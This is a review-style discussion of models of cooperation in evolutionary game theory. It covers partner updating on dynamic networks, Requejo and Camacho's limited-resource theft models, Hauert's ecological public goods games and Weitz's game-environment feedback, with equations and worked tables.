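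In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) found no minimum speed at which links had to change for cooperation to survive, although the earlier result had suggested one. Their groups of 24 played 12 rounds with payoffs of T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1. Players could propose a link to anyone, and the other player had to agree, but either could break a link alone. When players could change links at least every three rounds, 80% to 100% of them cooperated for most of the game, while cooperation declined on fixed networks. Even one change every three rounds increased cooperation significantly.

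The difference probably arises because players in the later experiment could choose their partners. A group of 20 has 190 pairs, so picking 10% of them gives each player about one opportunity per round to change a link. That is three times the slowest successful rate in the later experiment, but each opportunity involves a random person. Players in the later experiment could also see everyone's last five moves, so they could use their few changes on known cooperators.

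Participants rarely changed their links to punish defectors. Only about 10% of changes removed a link, and cooperators accepted roughly 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them. This was because a cooperator gained 4 points from a new link to another cooperator but saved only 1 by dropping a defector. When Wang, Suri and Watts raised a cooperator's loss from meeting a defector to 5 points and made two defectors who met lose 1 point each, cooperators did cut off defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

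These successes depend on people being able to cut links, so they do not show that network structure promotes cooperation. On a fixed network, a person can respond to a defecting neighbour only by defecting against all neighbours, including the cooperators, whereas cutting a link affects only the defector. When people can cut links, interaction rates depend on behaviour, as in Taylor and Nowak's model and in active linking, and cooperators meet each other more often wherever they started on the network.

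People also cooperate to attract partners, which players with fixed strategies cannot do. In the experiment by Wang, Suri and Watts, cooperation collapsed in the last rounds to the level on fixed networks, as expected if many people were cooperating to secure future links. Reputation also matters, because people need to know how others behaved to choose between them. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* criticises earlier experiments for not separating the effect of reputation from that of changing links.

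Links can also change too fast. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues observed 1,529 people on 90 networks and found the most cooperation when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed slowly, people kept as many as they could, even with defectors. When links changed very quickly, defectors attached themselves again faster than cooperators could get rid of them, which is also a weakness of active linking.

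Letting people move supports cooperation less effectively than letting them choose partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people could move short distances on a grid and played with whoever was next to them. Clusters of cooperators formed but soon dissolved, presumably because cooperators could walk away from a defector but could not stop one from moving in beside them.

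## Limited resources without structure: the models of Requejo and Camacho

Lattices, communities and active links help cooperators by changing who meets whom. Requejo and Camacho (2012), in *Coexistence of Cooperators and Defectors in Well Mixed Populations*, instead kept the population well mixed and let the payoffs change. Their players live on a limited supply of resources, and defectors steal from the others. When defectors become too common, their victims have too little left to be worth stealing from, and cooperators recover. Both types can therefore survive without assortment.

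### The rules of the 2012 model

Each individual has a store of resources. Four processes run side by side:

1. Resources flow in at a constant total rate, in portions that go to random individuals of either type.
2. Random pairs meet. A cooperator does nothing. A defector pays a cost Ec from its own store and takes an amount Er from its partner, or everything the partner has if that is less than Er. A defector with less than Ec cannot attack.
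3. An individual whose store exceeds a threshold Es divides into two copies of itself, each with half of the store.
4. Random individuals die with a fixed probability f, however much they have stored.

An empty store does not kill anyone, so the resource limits reproduction but not survival.

As long as stores are full, a single meeting has the payoffs below. The numbers in brackets are for Er = 600 and Ec = 200.

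| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 0 | −Er (−600) |
| Defector earns | Er − Ec (400) | −Ec (−200) |

Two defectors take the same amount from each other, so each loses only the resources it uses to attack. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma whenever Er > Ec > 0. They also match a donation game with 200 subtracted from every payoff. By not attacking, a cooperator spares its partner a loss of 600 and gives up a gain of 400, so b is 600 and c is 400. If stores were always full, defectors would take over.

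### How theft stops paying

Stores are not always full, so a defector often gets less than Er. Let H be the average amount it takes from a cooperator, and let a be the share of defectors who can afford to attack. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator loses aH(1 − x) per meeting on average. A defector gains aHx from cooperators and spends aEc on attacks, while thefts among defectors cancel out. The gap between the two types is therefore

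f(C) − f(D) = a(Ec − H).

Defectors do better than cooperators when the average haul exceeds the resources an attack uses, and worse otherwise. The share of cooperators cancels out of the formula, so it matters only through its effect on H.

When the number of defectors rises, they rob cooperators more often and cooperators' stores shrink. This hurts cooperators, who take longer to reach the threshold for dividing, but it also hurts defectors, because each theft yields less. If it hurts defectors more, they decline again and the population returns to its earlier mix. The reverse happens when defectors become rare, because cooperators' stores fill up and theft becomes worthwhile.

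If deaths are rare, cooperators and defectors balance where H equals Ec. At that point a player does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whichever type it meets. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, coexistence comes from the fixed payoffs. Requejo and Camacho describe their model as the first example of coexistence in a well-mixed population outside the snowdrift game.

### The equilibrium share of cooperators

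The balance condition follows from tracking the resources that each type holds. Every individual receives E₀ from the environment on average. Each type also loses the stores of its members who die, which comes to f times the average store, S(C) for cooperators and S(D) for defectors. In equilibrium, gains and losses cancel for both types:

E₀ − aH(1 − x) − f S(C) = 0

E₀ + aHx − aEc − f S(D) = 0

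Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

a(H − Ec) = f [S(D) − S(C)].

If deaths are much rarer than meetings, f is close to zero and H must equal Ec.

To find the share of cooperators at which this happens, one needs to know how H depends on x. The exact distribution of stores is hard to calculate, so Requejo and Camacho make a rough estimate. Suppose first that almost everyone cooperates and that stores are spread evenly between 0 and Es. A share 1 − Er/Es of cooperators has at least Er and loses Er to an attacker. The others lose everything they have, which is Er/2 on average. The average haul is then

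(1 − Er/Es) × Er + (Er/Es) × Er/2 = Er − Er²/2Es.

Requejo and Camacho then assume that the haul falls in proportion to x as cooperators become rarer and defectors rob each of them more often. Setting x(Er − Er²/2Es) equal to Ec gives the equilibrium share

x = Ec / (Er − Er²/2Es).

With Es = 1000, Er = 600 and Ec = 200, the denominator is 600 − 180 = 420, so about 48% of the population cooperates. If 60% cooperated, the average haul would be 252, so theft would yield a net gain and defectors would increase. If 30% cooperated, the average haul would be 126 and defectors would decline.

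The formula is only approximate. For Er = 700 and Ec = 300, it gives 66% cooperators, while Requejo and Camacho found 54% in simulations with one death per hundred meetings. They report that the haul in the simulations rises nonlinearly with x, and that a quadratic fit gives much better predictions. The formula also gives a positive share of cooperators for any attack cost above zero, because it assumes that defectors can steal nothing from a very rare cooperator. But such a cooperator still receives resources from the environment, and in the simulations defectors take over if the attack cost is low enough.

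The formula can even give an impossible answer. For Es = 1000, Er = 970 and Ec = 660, it gives a share of 1.32, whereas the two types coexist in the simulation with these values in the paper's first figure. One reason is that the formula assumes deaths are rare, but in this simulation they were as frequent as meetings. Another is that it assumes stores are spread evenly from zero. A cooperator that escapes theft starts with at least half of Es and can only gain, so when defectors are rare, nearly all cooperators have more than 500. The formula gives an average haul of just under 500 in that case, which is too low.

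The simulation results are robust. Populations that started with very different numbers of each type ended with the same mix. When Requejo and Camacho cut the resource inflow to a fifth, the population also fell to a fifth, but the share of cooperators hardly changed. Cooperators gained slightly as the population shrank, and defectors gained slightly as the inflow and population recovered. In a population of about 93, cooperators made up 53% on average, though chance could eliminate either type. In one run with a fluctuating inflow, the population dropped to 15 and the cooperators died out.

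Cooperators can also take over completely. When defectors spend Ec = 660 to steal at most Er = 670, they gain at most 10 per theft, and they lose resources on average because some victims have less than 670. Defectors died out in this case.

### A simpler version with two resource levels

Requejo and Camacho (2012), in *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources*, simplified each store to hold either one unit or nothing. The model can then be written as four equations that show which quantities matter.

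Only a defector that holds a unit can attack. It attacks random individuals at rate α and takes the victim's unit if the victim has one. In each attack it loses its own unit with probability q, so its average loss per attack is q units. An individual that holds a unit and gains another divides into two, each with one unit. Every individual dies at rate f.

Let c₀ and c₁ be the numbers of cooperators without and with a unit, d₁ the number of defectors with a unit, N the size of the population and E the total inflow. The equations for cooperators are

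dc₀/dt = αd₁c₁/N − (E/N)c₀ − fc₀

dc₁/dt = −αd₁c₁/N + (E/N)(c₀ + c₁) − fc₁.

The first term in each equation describes theft, which moves cooperators from c₁ to c₀. The second describes the inflow, which gives a unit to cooperators without one and makes the others divide. The last describes deaths. Two similar equations describe the defectors.

The inflow does not affect the mix. If the inflow and all four groups double, E/N stays the same and every term in these equations doubles, so a balanced population stays balanced. More resources produce more individuals, each with as much as before, as Thomas Malthus predicted for human populations.

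The mix of cooperators and defectors depends only on q and on α/f, which is the number of attacks a defector could make in an average lifetime if it always held a unit. With q = 0.7, cooperators die out when α/f is 1 but coexist with defectors when it is 10.

One can find the threshold by asking when a few cooperators increase among defectors. Let m be the number of units that an individual receives from the environment in an average lifetime, and h the number of times that defectors attack it. At the threshold, a cooperator has one birth per lifetime on average. It divides when it receives a unit while already holding one, so it must hold a unit for a share 1/m of the time. The numbers of cooperators losing their only unit and leaving the empty state must also balance:

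h/m = (m + 1)(1 − 1/m).

This simplifies to h = m² − 1, so rare cooperators increase if m² > 1 + h. The table applies this condition to a population of defectors with q = 0.7.

| Possible attacks per lifetime, α/f | Defectors holding a unit | m | h | m² | 1 + h | Rare cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | decline |
| 10 | 30% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | increase |

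The threshold is at about 3.5 attacks for q = 0.7, and at about 17 for q = 0.5.

Surprisingly, more attacks help cooperators. Requejo and Camacho explain that defectors also attack each other, which leaves fewer of them able to attack. Attacks also waste resources, which makes the population smaller, so each individual receives more from the environment, and m doubles in the table.

With q = 0.7 and α/f = 10, the equations give a population of about half cooperators. About 61% of cooperators hold a unit, so attacking one yields 0.61 units on average but uses up 0.7. Defectors persist despite this loss because only a third of them hold a unit, so they lose less than cooperators do when they die. The term with f in the balance condition accounts for this difference, but the approximation for rare deaths omits that term.

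The outcome also depends on whether individuals need the resource to stay alive, as they need sugar, or only to reproduce. In an earlier paper, *Evolution of cooperation mediated by limiting resources* (2011), Requejo and Camacho assumed that they need it for both, and found that cooperators can take over the entire population. In the two-level version of that model, individuals use up resources over time, and an individual with none left dies if it needs a unit or is attacked. Defectors take over if q is below 0.62 and cooperators if it is above 0.72. The two can coexist only between these values.

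### Scarcity in a population of constant size

In the models so far, a poor environment does not help cooperators more than a rich one. This changes if something other than the resource, such as space, limits population size. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) keeps the two resource levels but makes deaths exactly match births. Each individual receives γ units per unit of time, so a smaller supply now reduces each individual's share instead of the number of individuals.

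The outcome depends on q and on β = α/γ, the attack rate divided by the supply per head. One can think of β as the number of attacks an armed defector could make in the time it takes an individual to receive one unit. A high β means resources are scarce or attacks are frequent.

The condition m² > 1 + h still holds. If β is large, a population of defectors has m close to βq² and h close to βq. The condition then becomes β²q⁴ > 1 + βq, and ignoring the 1 gives

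β > 1/q³.

For q = 0.5, this approximation gives a threshold of 8, while the numerical solution is 7.58. Much greater scarcity is required when an attack takes little from the attacker, with a threshold of about 125 for q = 0.2.

Above the threshold, the two types coexist. For q = 0.5, the equations give a cooperator share of about 0.53 × (1 − 7.58/β). Cooperators make up 33% of the population at β = 20, and their share never exceeds 53%, however scarce the resource becomes.

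Requejo and Camacho suggest that scarcity helps cooperators because fewer defectors have the resources to attack. They show that scarcity does not make theft less profitable. When cooperators and defectors coexist, the average amount stolen per attack depends only on q and stays the same as β rises. The table compares births among defectors with births among a few cooperators who live among them, for q = 0.5. The unit of time is the average interval between two attacks by a defector who has the resources to attack.

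| | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors able to attack | 32% | 10% |
| Births per 1,000 defectors | 117 | 10 |
| Births per 1,000 cooperators | 95 | 21 |

When the supply falls to a quarter, births fall to about a twelfth among defectors but only to about a fifth among cooperators. A defector that holds a unit keeps attacking at the same rate however little it receives, so it has usually lost its unit by the time the next one arrives. A cooperator keeps its unit until a defector takes it, and fewer defectors can now do so.

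Requejo and Camacho propose testing this in a chemostat, a vessel in which researchers can control the nutrient supply while keeping a culture's size roughly constant. In their view, the model is consistent with experiments in which cooperative yeast and bacteria survived at low glucose concentrations. However, those experiments did not measure β or q, and their cooperators produced something useful, whereas the model's cooperators only refrain from stealing.

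### Does the result apply to helping?

Cooperation in these models means not stealing. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) distinguishes three types: altruists, who pay to help others; free-riders, who do nothing; and parasites, who pay to take from others. Free-riders count as defectors against altruists but as cooperators against parasites. Both pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, but Requejo-Martínez calls the two dilemmas fundamentally different because altruists create a new benefit, while free-riders only avoid the waste that parasites cause.

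If payoffs are fixed, the difference does not affect which type spreads. Requejo-Martínez shows that relatedness or population structure can protect free-riders from parasites if it provides an assortment greater than 1 − Ec/Er, which is 2/3 for Er = 600 and Ec = 200. On a large network with four neighbours each, the rule b/c > k would require Er to be more than four times Er − Ec, so the attack cost Ec would have to exceed 450. In the well-mixed resource model, the approximate formula predicts that an attack cost of 200 is enough for coexistence. The comparison is loose because the network rule assumes weak selection, but it suggests that limited stores can replace a good deal of structure.

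The two dilemmas no longer work the same way once stores can run out. Suppose cooperators give up c to provide others with b, but only while they have enough to do so. In a well-mixed population, both types receive the same amount of help, but only cooperators give up resources to provide it. Empty stores make cooperators help less often, which reduces their disadvantage but never turns it into an advantage. With theft, the defector bears the cost, and its gain depends on how much the victim has left.

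The model in *Competition for resources may reinforce the evolution of altruism* (van Baalen and Yamauchi, 2019) supports this argument. Individuals need a resource item to reproduce, and helpers reduce their neighbours' death rate while raising their own. Without spatial structure, rare helpers grow at rate uR − d(1 + C) and selfish individuals at rate uR − d, where uR is the birth rate, d the basic death rate and C the cost of helping. Selfish individuals use up the resource until their own growth rate is zero, so the helpers' growth rate is −dC, which is always negative. Limited resources alone therefore do not help altruists in this model.

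Limited resources also don't always let two types coexist when neither steals. Requejo-Martínez analyses competition between a fast but wasteful consumer and a slow but efficient one, as happens between microbes that process sugar in different ways. Suppose the efficient type takes twice as long to use up the same resources. It dies out if it produces fewer than 1.33 times as many offspring from them as the fast type, and takes over if it produces more than 1.5 times as many. Between these values, the winner depends on the starting mix. The two types never coexist stably, because neither becomes less successful as it becomes more common.

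### Other conditions for coexistence

Defectors must also bear the cost of attacks that bring in little or nothing. If attacks had no cost, every successful theft would be a gain and defectors would take over. The same would happen if defectors could tell which victims had something worth taking. In the two-level model, a defector that attacked only individuals holding a unit would gain 1 at a cost of q, so every attack would yield a net gain. Requejo and Camacho assume simple organisms that can't tell victims apart in this way, which makes sense for many microbes but less so for animals that can inspect a victim first.

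The size of an attack and the resources it uses (Ec) are also fixed, since offspring inherit them without mutation. A defector whose attacks used fewer resources would do better than other defectors and would presumably replace them. The cooperators' share would then fall. By the approximate formula, it drops from 48% to 24% when Ec is lowered from 200 to 100. The models therefore show that coexistence is stable against changes in the numbers of the two types, but not that it would survive the evolution of more efficient attacks.

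These models remove the dilemma rather than show how cooperators can overcome it, but the game changes because defectors steal resources. By contrast, *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) specifies one payoff table for abundance and another for scarcity, and chooses the second to favour cooperators. Requejo and Camacho's result is more informative because they derive the change in payoffs from the movement of resources between individuals.

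Requejo-Martínez goes further and calls the coexistence an exception to the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species with the same niche cannot coexist indefinitely. This is debatable because, although both types receive the same resource from the environment, defectors also take it from other individuals' stores. One could equally say that defectors and cooperators occupy different niches, as parasites and their hosts do.

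### Adding space or a network

Requejo and Camacho expected limited resources and spatial structure to reinforce each other, because each can protect cooperators on its own. They added in one of the 2012 papers that space might lead to unexpected results.

*Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks under limited resources* (Veradi Isfahani and Fazileh, 2014) tested this by putting the 2012 model on a network with hubs. The network changes as individuals are born and die. A newborn is linked to its parent and to other individuals, preferably those who already have many links. Individuals meet only their neighbours. With Es = 1000, one death per hundred meetings and a net gain of 200 from a full theft, cooperators established themselves and eliminated defectors at lower attack costs than in a well-mixed population, and the range of attack costs in which the two types coexist was narrower.

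This supports the expectation, but only for one kind of network. The simulations started with 100 individuals, and the inflow of 20,000 probably supported only a few hundred, judging by the population sizes in the original model. Each result averages ten runs, so some of the narrowing might come from chance extinctions. Veradi Isfahani and Fazileh suggest that cooperators at hubs benefit from being surrounded by relatives, but they did not look for clusters and say that the mechanism needs further study. Linking newborns to their parents creates assortment regardless of the hubs. Comparing this network with a regular one that grows in the same way would show how much the hubs add.

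Other studies combine scarcity and space without theft from stores, so they test the general idea but not this model. *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatial Network with Limited Resource* (Wang and Wang, 2015) used the payoffs of Nowak and May on a 100×100 grid where each player had four neighbours and its own probability of cooperating. Players divided a fixed supply in proportion to their payoffs, used one unit each to stay alive, and died if they received less. A neighbour's offspring then took the empty place.

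With a temptation b of 1.1, nearly everyone cooperated when the supply was barely above one unit per player, and cooperation fell as the supply increased. At high temptation, cooperation was greatest at an intermediate supply of about 1.2 units per player. Scarcity affected cooperation partly by strengthening selection. When the supply was 1.9 units, few players died, so most kept their initial strategy and the average probability of cooperating stayed near 0.5. Abundance mainly prevented either type from replacing the other, rather than favouring defectors.

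Harsh conditions also helped cooperators in the spatial model of *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run* (2013), where individuals had to benefit from cooperation to survive. A higher cost of living hurt cooperators at first, but groups with few cooperators died out, and cooperation became more common in the long run. In *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (2014), cooperators in a group game died out when the initial amount of common resources was too large. This happened on a lattice, on a ring, and when players formed groups at random, so the harm from abundance did not depend on a particular structure.

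Van Baalen and Yamauchi's model shows more clearly how scarcity and space can work together. On a grid, helpers can spread among selfish individuals. When the benefit parameter was ten times the cost parameter, helping evolved to a level that raised an isolated individual's death rate by about 6%. Resource items move across the grid before individuals use them, so clusters of relatives compete with other clusters some distance away. This competition keeps the population sparse and the clusters apart, which makes it harder for selfish individuals to mix with helpers.

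Slower renewal of the resource made conditions harsher and led to more helping. But helping declined when individuals were better at taking up the resource, even though this might also make it scarcer. Better uptake meant faster reproduction, so the population became denser and the clusters mixed. Scarcity therefore helped altruists only when it kept the population sparse. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* similarly concludes that high mortality can help cooperators invade, but that they still need assortment.

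## Populations whose density or environment responds to cooperation

In van Baalen and Yamauchi's model, scarcity helps altruists only when it keeps the population sparse, and even then they need spatial structure. If players cooperate in groups, however, low density can help cooperators without spatial structure, because a sparse population forms smaller groups.

### When a contribution repays its giver

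In the public goods game, each cooperator contributes c, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all S members of its group. A cooperator gets rc/S back from its own contribution, so in randomly formed groups cooperators earn more on average than defectors only if r > S.

If groups stay the same size and every contribution adds the same amount, either cooperators or defectors take over. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) shows that the two can coexist even in groups of fixed size if additional contributions add less. Suppose each contribution costs 1, the first adds 3 to the pot, and each further one adds half as much as the one before. In random pairs, the population settles at two thirds cooperators, but in groups of four the cooperators die out.

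### How density sets the group size

In *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006), group size depends on population density. Cooperators have density x, defectors have density y, and the remaining z = 1 − x − y is empty space. A player looks for N − 1 partners, and each search fails with probability z. Groups are therefore small when the population is sparse, and a player who finds no partners does not play.

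Births also require empty space. A player with average payoff f reproduces at rate z(1 + f), where the 1 is a baseline birth rate, and dies at rate d:

dx/dt = x[z(1 + f(C)) − d]

dy/dt = y[z(1 + f(D)) − d]

With c = 1, the payoffs are

f(D) = r × x/(1 − z) × [1 − (1 − zᴺ)/(N(1 − z))]

f(C) − f(D) = r(1 − zᴺ)/(N(1 − z)) − 1 − (r − 1)zᴺ⁻¹.

In the second formula, the first term is the average of r/S over all group sizes, and the 1 is the cost of contributing. The last term corrects for players who found no partners. The gap depends on the population's density, but not on how many of its members cooperate. The table gives examples for r = 3 and groups of up to eight.

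| Population density | Average group size, when a game takes place | Average return on a contribution of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| 0.31 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 0.47 |

At a death rate of 1.2, cooperators on their own reach a density of 0.60, where a contribution returns only 0.62, so defectors can invade. As defectors spread, the pots shrink, births fall and density drops. Below a density of 0.31, contributors get back more than they put in, so the cooperators' share rises again, which raises births and density. The population settles at a density of 0.31, with 40% of its members cooperating.

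This mechanism belongs to the second of the two routes to survival, a change in payoffs, because cooperators and defectors always meet cooperators equally often. Defectors undermine the conditions that favour them, as in Requejo and Camacho's models of theft, but here cooperators produce a benefit for others, whereas in those models they only refrain from stealing.

### Coexistence, cycles and extinction

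A group needs at least two members, so the two types can coexist only if r is above 2. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) worked out the remaining conditions in *Ecological public goods games* and found the following outcomes for N = 8 and d = 1.2.

| Multiplication factor r | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|
| below 2.08 | extinction; no balance between the types exists |
| 2.08 to 2.37 | extinction; a balance exists but is unstable |
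| 2.37 to 3.52 | coexistence, after swings that die down |
| 3.52 to 6.53 | coexistence, without swings near the balance |
| above 6.53 | cooperators only |

Cooperators can take over even though r is below 8, because the population never becomes dense enough to fill every group.

At any r in the table, the population can still die out if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors. Defectors cannot survive alone when the death rate exceeds the baseline birth rate. Cooperators alone also die out if they are too sparse to find partners, which at r = 3 means a starting density below about 0.017. By the formula of Hauert and colleagues, even a population of cooperators with r = 3 dies out at any starting density once the death rate d exceeds about 2.07.

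If the death rate is below the baseline birth rate, the population never goes extinct. At d = 0.8, defectors alone settle at a density of 0.2, which is sparse enough for a few cooperators to invade if r exceeds 2.55. The two types then coexist from any starting mix. Above r = 7.10, cooperators take over. This is a stronger success than on many of the networks, where cooperators must start with a substantial share or appear in the right place.

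Lasting cycles are rare. In a correction to their first analysis, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli report them for N = 8, d = 0.5 and r = 2.76, just below the value of 2.767 at which the balance becomes stable. At slightly lower r, the swings grow until the population dies out. Without baseline births, the balance becomes stable at

r = N(N^(1/(N−1)) − 1),

and stable cycles appear just below this value if N is at most 8. But with no baseline births, the birth rate of a cooperator among many defectors can be negative, which makes no biological sense. When Hauert and colleagues raised the baseline just enough to prevent this, they found stable cycles only in groups of up to six. With a baseline of 1, as in the examples above, they found none.

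All of this depends on density being free to change. If the death rate adjusted to keep density constant, the equations would reduce to the replicator equation. The return on a contribution would then be constant, and one type would take over. Variation in group size can also help when something other than density causes it. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) found in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* that random variation in neighbourhood size favours coexistence in a game where returns first increase and then diminish as more players contribute.

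### The same game in space

*Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods* (Wakano, Nowak and Hauert, 2009) adds space to these equations and changes nothing else, so its model is an unusually direct test of what structure contributes once density can respond to cooperation. Each place has its own densities of cooperators and defectors, and both types diffuse from denser to sparser places. Diffusion adds the term D(C)∇²x to the equation for cooperators and D(D)∇²y to the equation for defectors, where D(C) and D(D) set how fast each type spreads.

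For N = 8 and d = 1.2, the well-mixed population dies out whenever r is below 2.3658, but a spatial population can survive at lower values of r.

| r | Diffusion of defectors relative to cooperators | Well-mixed population | Population in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 10 times as fast | dies out | survives in fixed spots and stripes |
| 2.34 | twice as fast | dies out | survives in patterns that never stop changing |
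| 2.40 | 10 times as fast | survives from suitable starts | survives in fixed spots and stripes |

At r = 2.34, the simulation started with a small disc of cooperators and defectors, each at a density of 0.1, in an otherwise empty square. Wakano and Hauert give the equilibrium densities for a well-mixed population at this r as 0.062 for cooperators and 0.075 for defectors. If a well-mixed population starts near this equilibrium, the densities swing more and more widely until the population dies out.

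Patterns form because cooperators and defectors affect their surroundings over different distances. Where cooperators happen to be slightly denser, pots are larger and both types have more offspring. The extra defectors spread outwards faster than the cooperators and reduce cooperation around the patch, so both types become rare there. Further out, few defectors remain, so cooperators can build up another patch, and the process repeats. Fast diffusion helps defectors reach these patches but also carries them away before they can fully exploit them.

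This differs from the clusters on Nowak and May's lattice, where cooperators survive because their neighbours stay put. Here diffusion keeps mixing the two types, so cooperators cannot shut defectors out. When Wakano and colleagues held the density constant, cooperators disappeared whether or not the model included space. Given the payoff formula, this result must apply only to densities at which contributing does not raise the contributor's own payoff, which at r = 2.34 means densities above about 0.14. At a lower fixed density, cooperators would win even without space. For r between 2.24 and 2.37, then, changing density and diffusion can together save the population, but changing density alone cannot, nor can diffusion at a constant high density.

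But the gain is modest. The lower of the two values, 2.24, is only about 5% below the well-mixed population's threshold of 2.37, and that population already supports coexistence from there up to 6.53. Above about 3.3, the patterns vanish and space makes no difference to the final mix. Between 2.37 and 3.3, space can raise the population's density and the share of cooperators, and it lets the population recover from a wider range of starting conditions.

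The size of the effect also depends on which type moves faster. If cooperators diffuse faster than defectors, space hardly matters, except in a small range near r = 2.37. Wakano and colleagues justify faster defectors by arguing that defectors exhaust local resources and have to move on, while cooperators benefit from staying where they have built up a resource. This is plausible, but they assume the difference in speed rather than derive it, since each type in their model diffuses at a constant rate whatever the local conditions.

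One application is antibiotic resistance. Some resistant bacteria release an enzyme that also protects the cells around them. The model implies that fast-moving susceptible bacteria that rely on this protection could make the resistant strain denser and more likely to survive. The equations do not include chance events, so they cannot predict how often a small patch of bacteria would die out at random.

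### Temporary gains while populations grow

Density can also favour cooperators for a while without protecting them in the long run. Requejo and Camacho cite a 2010 model by Melbinger, Cremer and Frey in which cooperators and defectors coexist only temporarily. A simple calculation shows how growth can produce a temporary gain.

Suppose that one group starts with 90 cooperators and 10 defectors, and another with 10 cooperators and 90 defectors. In each generation, a defector leaves 1 + s offspring, where s is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves 0.1 fewer. After four generations, cooperators have lost ground in both groups:

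| | Start | After four generations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cooperative group | 100 | 1,057 |
| Its share of cooperators | 90% | 88% |
| Size of the other group | 100 | 136 |
| Its share of cooperators | 10% | 7% |
| Cooperators in the whole population | 50% | 79% |

The overall share rises because the cooperative group has grown about tenfold and the other has hardly grown at all. If neither group can grow much beyond 1,000, the cooperative group is no longer larger once the slower group catches up. The overall share is then the average of the two groups' shares, which is below 48% and still falling.

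The gain also requires structure because the groups must start with different shares of cooperators. If both had started at 50%, they would have grown equally fast and cooperators would have declined from the first generation. For the gain to last, the groups would have to break up and form new ones with unequal shares before the slower groups caught up.

### When behaviour changes the environment

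Players can also change the value of cooperating by altering their environment. When many people skip vaccination, for example, outbreaks become more likely and vaccination becomes more attractive. Bacteria that release useful nutrients may have an advantage while the nutrients are scarce, but lose it once they have made the nutrients plentiful.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, describe the environment by a number n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (rich). Each payoff is a weighted average of its value in a depleted environment, marked 0, and its value in a rich one, marked 1. For example, R = (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁. In this model x is again the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, and

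ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f(C) − f(D)]

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

Cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it. The constant θ is the strength of restoration relative to degradation, and ε sets how fast strategies change compared with the environment.

Suppose that defection is always the better choice in a rich environment and cooperation is always the better choice in a depleted one. Defectors then spread while resources are plentiful and use them up, after which cooperators return and restore them. Weitz and colleagues prove that these swings grow instead of dying down if

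(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

The left side compares a player's gain from defecting in a rich environment when its partner defects with its gain when its partner cooperates. The right side makes the same comparison for the gain from cooperating in a depleted environment. The swings therefore grow when each strategy's advantage is largest where that strategy is already common. Players then keep the prevailing strategy for longer, so the environment moves further towards one extreme before they switch. Two examples from the paper, both with θ = 2, give opposite outcomes.

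| | Cycles | Settles |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting against a cooperator, rich environment | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gain from defecting against a defector, rich environment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gain from cooperating with a cooperator, depleted environment | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain from cooperating with a defector, depleted environment | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Right side of the condition | 0.17 | 0.63 |

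In the example that settles, the population ends with one third cooperators and n at about 0.40. The share of cooperators at a balance of this kind is 1/(1 + θ), whatever the payoffs. If cooperators restore the environment more effectively, fewer are needed to maintain it, so their share falls. At θ = 4 it would be 20%.

The speed ε does not affect whether the population cycles or settles. If the two sides of the condition are equal, the swings neither grow nor shrink.

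Coexistence is precarious when the swings grow, because the population spends longer and longer periods made up almost entirely of one type, with the environment almost fully rich or depleted. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated the process with 10,000 players and found that chance eventually ended the cycle.

The survival of cooperators in the model is also largely assumed, because it depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses for a depleted environment. If defection is still the better choice there, everyone ends up defecting and the environment collapses. It also collapses if cooperation is the better choice only when one's partner cooperates too. The environment can avoid collapse only if, when it is depleted, a player gets a higher payoff from cooperating with a defector than from defecting against one (S₀ > P₀).

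Even that may not be enough for the environment to recover. If defecting against a cooperator still gives a higher payoff than cooperating in a depleted environment, cooperators and defectors coexist there, and the environment recovers only if θ(S₀ − P₀) > T₀ − R₀. With θ = 2 and S₀ − P₀ = 1, recovery requires more than a third of the players to cooperate. When T₀ − R₀ is 1, half of them cooperate and the environment recovers. When T₀ − R₀ is 3, only a quarter cooperate and it stays depleted.

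### Environmental feedback on a lattice

Lin and Weitz also placed players on a 100×100 lattice where each interacted with its four neighbours. Every site had its own resource level, and resources could spread between sites. As before, a rich environment always favoured defection. The payoffs in a depleted environment varied between simulations.

Spatial structure could prevent collapse when players in the depleted environment got higher payoffs by matching their partner's behaviour. In a well-mixed population, these payoffs always lead to collapse, because rare cooperators seldom meet each other. On the lattice, cooperators formed clusters and could restore the resources around them.

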